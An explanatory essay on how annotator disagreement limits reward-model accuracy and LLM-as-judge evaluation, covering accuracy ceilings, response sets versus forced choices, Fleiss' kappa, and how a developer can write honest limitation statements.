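InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which puts the best possible accuracy for a reward model between 72.6% and 83.6%. The lower limit applies if every case is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper limit applies if every case splits about 84 to 16. The reward model's accuracy on the annotators it learned from was 72.4%. If both figures come from similar cases, the model was somewhere between about as good as possible and up to 11 points short, and only more labels per case could narrow that range.

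A fixed accuracy target makes more sense in fields where the answer is usually a matter of fact, such as whether an AI system saved the right file. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge AI systems operating a computer, and describes about 90% accuracy as a common working requirement. The best model it tested reached 89.7%. That requirement is reasonable for such tasks, but no model could legitimately meet it on preference labels with an accuracy ceiling of 80%.

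Disagreement can also become an excuse for a weak model. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the designers' choices and describe its 61.1% accuracy as approaching the 74.1% ceiling for a single designer. But guessing gets 50%, so the model covered less than half the distance between chance and the ceiling.

Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. When preferences split 60 to 40, a model that gives the popular answer a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 are equally accurate. Their average logistic losses are 0.67 and 1.85, so reporting the loss would show that the second model is overconfident.

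Averaging scores over several benchmarks also hides the difference between how well a reward model judges correctness and how well it predicts preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes PPE Preference, which contains 16,000 pairs labelled by Chatbot Arena users, and JudgeBench, which tests correctness. One model might score 95% on correctness and 65% on preferences, while another scores 85% and 75%. Both average 80%, but a developer who wants true answers should choose the first.

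### When more than one rating is defensible

Someone who finds two answers equally acceptable still has to pick one if the form requires it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how this affects evaluation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They contrast a forced choice with a response set, in which a person marks every rating they consider reasonable. They call a task indeterminate when an item has several reasonable ratings.

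Suppose 60% of students are well-off and would accept either of two answers about paying for university, while the poorer 40% would accept only answer B, which mentions grants. If the well-off students pick A when forced to choose, A gets 60% of the labels. Response sets, which record every answer a student accepts, would show that everyone accepts B and only 60% accept A. If instead the poorer students accepted either answer but picked B, and the well-off students accepted only A, the forced choices would be the same, but everyone would accept A and only 40% would accept B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many such patterns can fit the same forced choices.

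They then tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 tasks, such as rating whether a summary is fluent. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. The human raters had made only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who chose a negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They could measure this rate for the judges, and on fluency it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. A judge can therefore match people's forced choices while disagreeing with them about what is acceptable.

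In the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked as the best judge on one standard measure of agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the better estimate of how many summaries people would call fluent, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error. This happened even assuming that people accepted only the rating they had picked. The experiment is good evidence that the format of the question can change which judge looks best, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had to model people's response sets and assumed one rate for all the items in a task.

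Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option where possible, and otherwise collecting response sets. A developer who already has forced choices can ask for both formats on a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items rated in both formats worked almost as well as complete knowledge of how people turn response sets into choices. If that is impossible, they advise comparing the full spread of ratings instead of the most common one.

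### Checks to run before writing

A developer can test most of the assumptions in a limitation statement, provided the dataset has the right structure.

| Check | Data it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask some annotators again | The same people, some days later | How much of the disagreement is wavering |
| Report accuracy by level of agreement | Several labels per case | Whether a good average hides failure on divided cases |
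| Merge the labels by a second rule | Several labels per case | Whether a ranking depends on the rule |
| Remove the least consistent annotators | Repeated labels linked to each person | Whether a few people drive a result |
| Relabel a sample by another method | Experts, ratings or a second panel | Whether the labels measure what the developer wants |

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) includes a check of the third kind, with one Bradley-Terry model trained on the shares of annotators who chose each answer and another trained on majority labels. If both models lead to the same conclusion, a paper can report that in one sentence.

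A developer who removes annotators for inconsistency should measure it by repeating questions, not by comparing ratings of different prompts. The paper should report results with and without these annotators, so that readers don't have to trust the developer's view of who is reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest investigating how annotators interpret the criteria, to catch those who are consistent but understand the instructions differently.

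In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the researchers used one language model to label 2,400 answers, then relabelled them with three others. The preference stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in only 1.2%, so the labels don't depend much on which judge they used. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures that haven't been properly validated can give false security, and the four language models may share the same mistakes.

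The paper also shows why raw agreement can mislead. The four judges agreed 84.3% of the time about whether an answer was faithful, which sounds high. But almost all the verdicts were the same, so chance alone would have produced 74.7%. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.843 - 0.747}{1 - 0.747} \approx 0.38$$

On correctness, with the same rate of chance agreement, the judges agreed 94.2% of the time and kappa was 0.77.

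### Rewriting the vague sentence

Suppose a developer has trained a reward model on students' choices between answers about paying for university, and has so far written only that preferences are subjective. What should replace this depends on the target. The survey details below are invented, like the students. If the developer wants accurate answers, the paragraph might read:

> The developers use the score to estimate which of two answers is more accurate about financial aid. They asked 500 students "Which answer is better?" and kept the majority label for each case. These labels are evidence of accuracy only if students know the rules and judge by them. That assumption probably fails for grants, because 60% of the students came from well-off families and had little reason to learn the income limits, and because students may prefer an answer for being short. Financial-aid officers checked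 200 cases against the official rules. The majority label matched their verdict in 92% of cases about loans and 61% of cases about grants. The claim that the new chatbot is more accurate than the old one therefore applies only to loans. On grants, the old chatbot was more accurate according to the officers.

If the developer wants the answers that help students most on average, the paragraph has to be different:

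The developers want the score to rank answers by their average utility to the chatbot's users, 40% of whom come from poorer families. They asked a group of students, 40% of them also from poorer families, "Which answer would you rather get?", kept every label and fitted one score per answer. A label doesn't record how much a student gains from an answer, so the ranking is probably wrong where an answer matters a great deal to a minority. When 300 students rated two of the answers from 0 to 1, the general tips averaged 0.40 and the answer with grants averaged 0.70, although 60% preferred the general tips. The developers therefore don't recommend the general tips for students whose income they don't know. This recommendation assumes that all students use the rating scale in the same way. It would change if poorer students' ratings overstated their benefit more than sixfold, or if fewer than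 10% of users were poorer.

The problems described in the two paragraphs need different remedies. Aid officers can correct a label about an income limit, but they can't say how much a student values a shorter answer.

### Is disclosure enough?

Suppose the developer publishes the second paragraph but releases the chatbot anyway, and it still gives the general tips to nearly everyone. Some would say that the paper itself is still adequate. Every measurement rests on assumptions, and authors who had to fix every misfit they found would have a reason not to look. The alternatives also rest on assumptions, since training on shares of labels requires several labels per case and using ratings requires a common scale. A reader who knows the score's limits can decide whether it suits their purpose.

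But the students asking about university will never read the paper. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators more than the people a model affects. In the health-care example, a note explaining that cost was used as a proxy for need would not have got any of the overlooked patients into the programme. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that people shouldn't use a measurement in a context where it would compromise values they want to uphold.

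Disclosing the misfit is enough when it doesn't affect the conclusion. A paper that compares two ways of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same labels need only say that the scores may not reflect average utility, because its result concerns only the fit. A paper that claims to identify the best answer has to narrow the claim, perhaps to "the answer these annotators chose most often", and should do so in the abstract too, since many people read nothing else. Ouyang and colleagues narrowed their claim in this way when they described whose preferences InstructGPT followed.

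A developer who releases a system should do more than word their claims more narrowly. If they know that the general tips leave poorer students uninformed, and they could mention grants while making the answer only slightly worse for everyone else, they should change what the chatbot does. It is harder to say what they should do when they only suspect that the assumption doesn't fit and a full investigation would be expensive. Jacobs and Wallach accept that testing validity takes time. But the 100 items in Guerdan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a first check can be small, and a developer who skips even that should state that nobody has tested the assumption.
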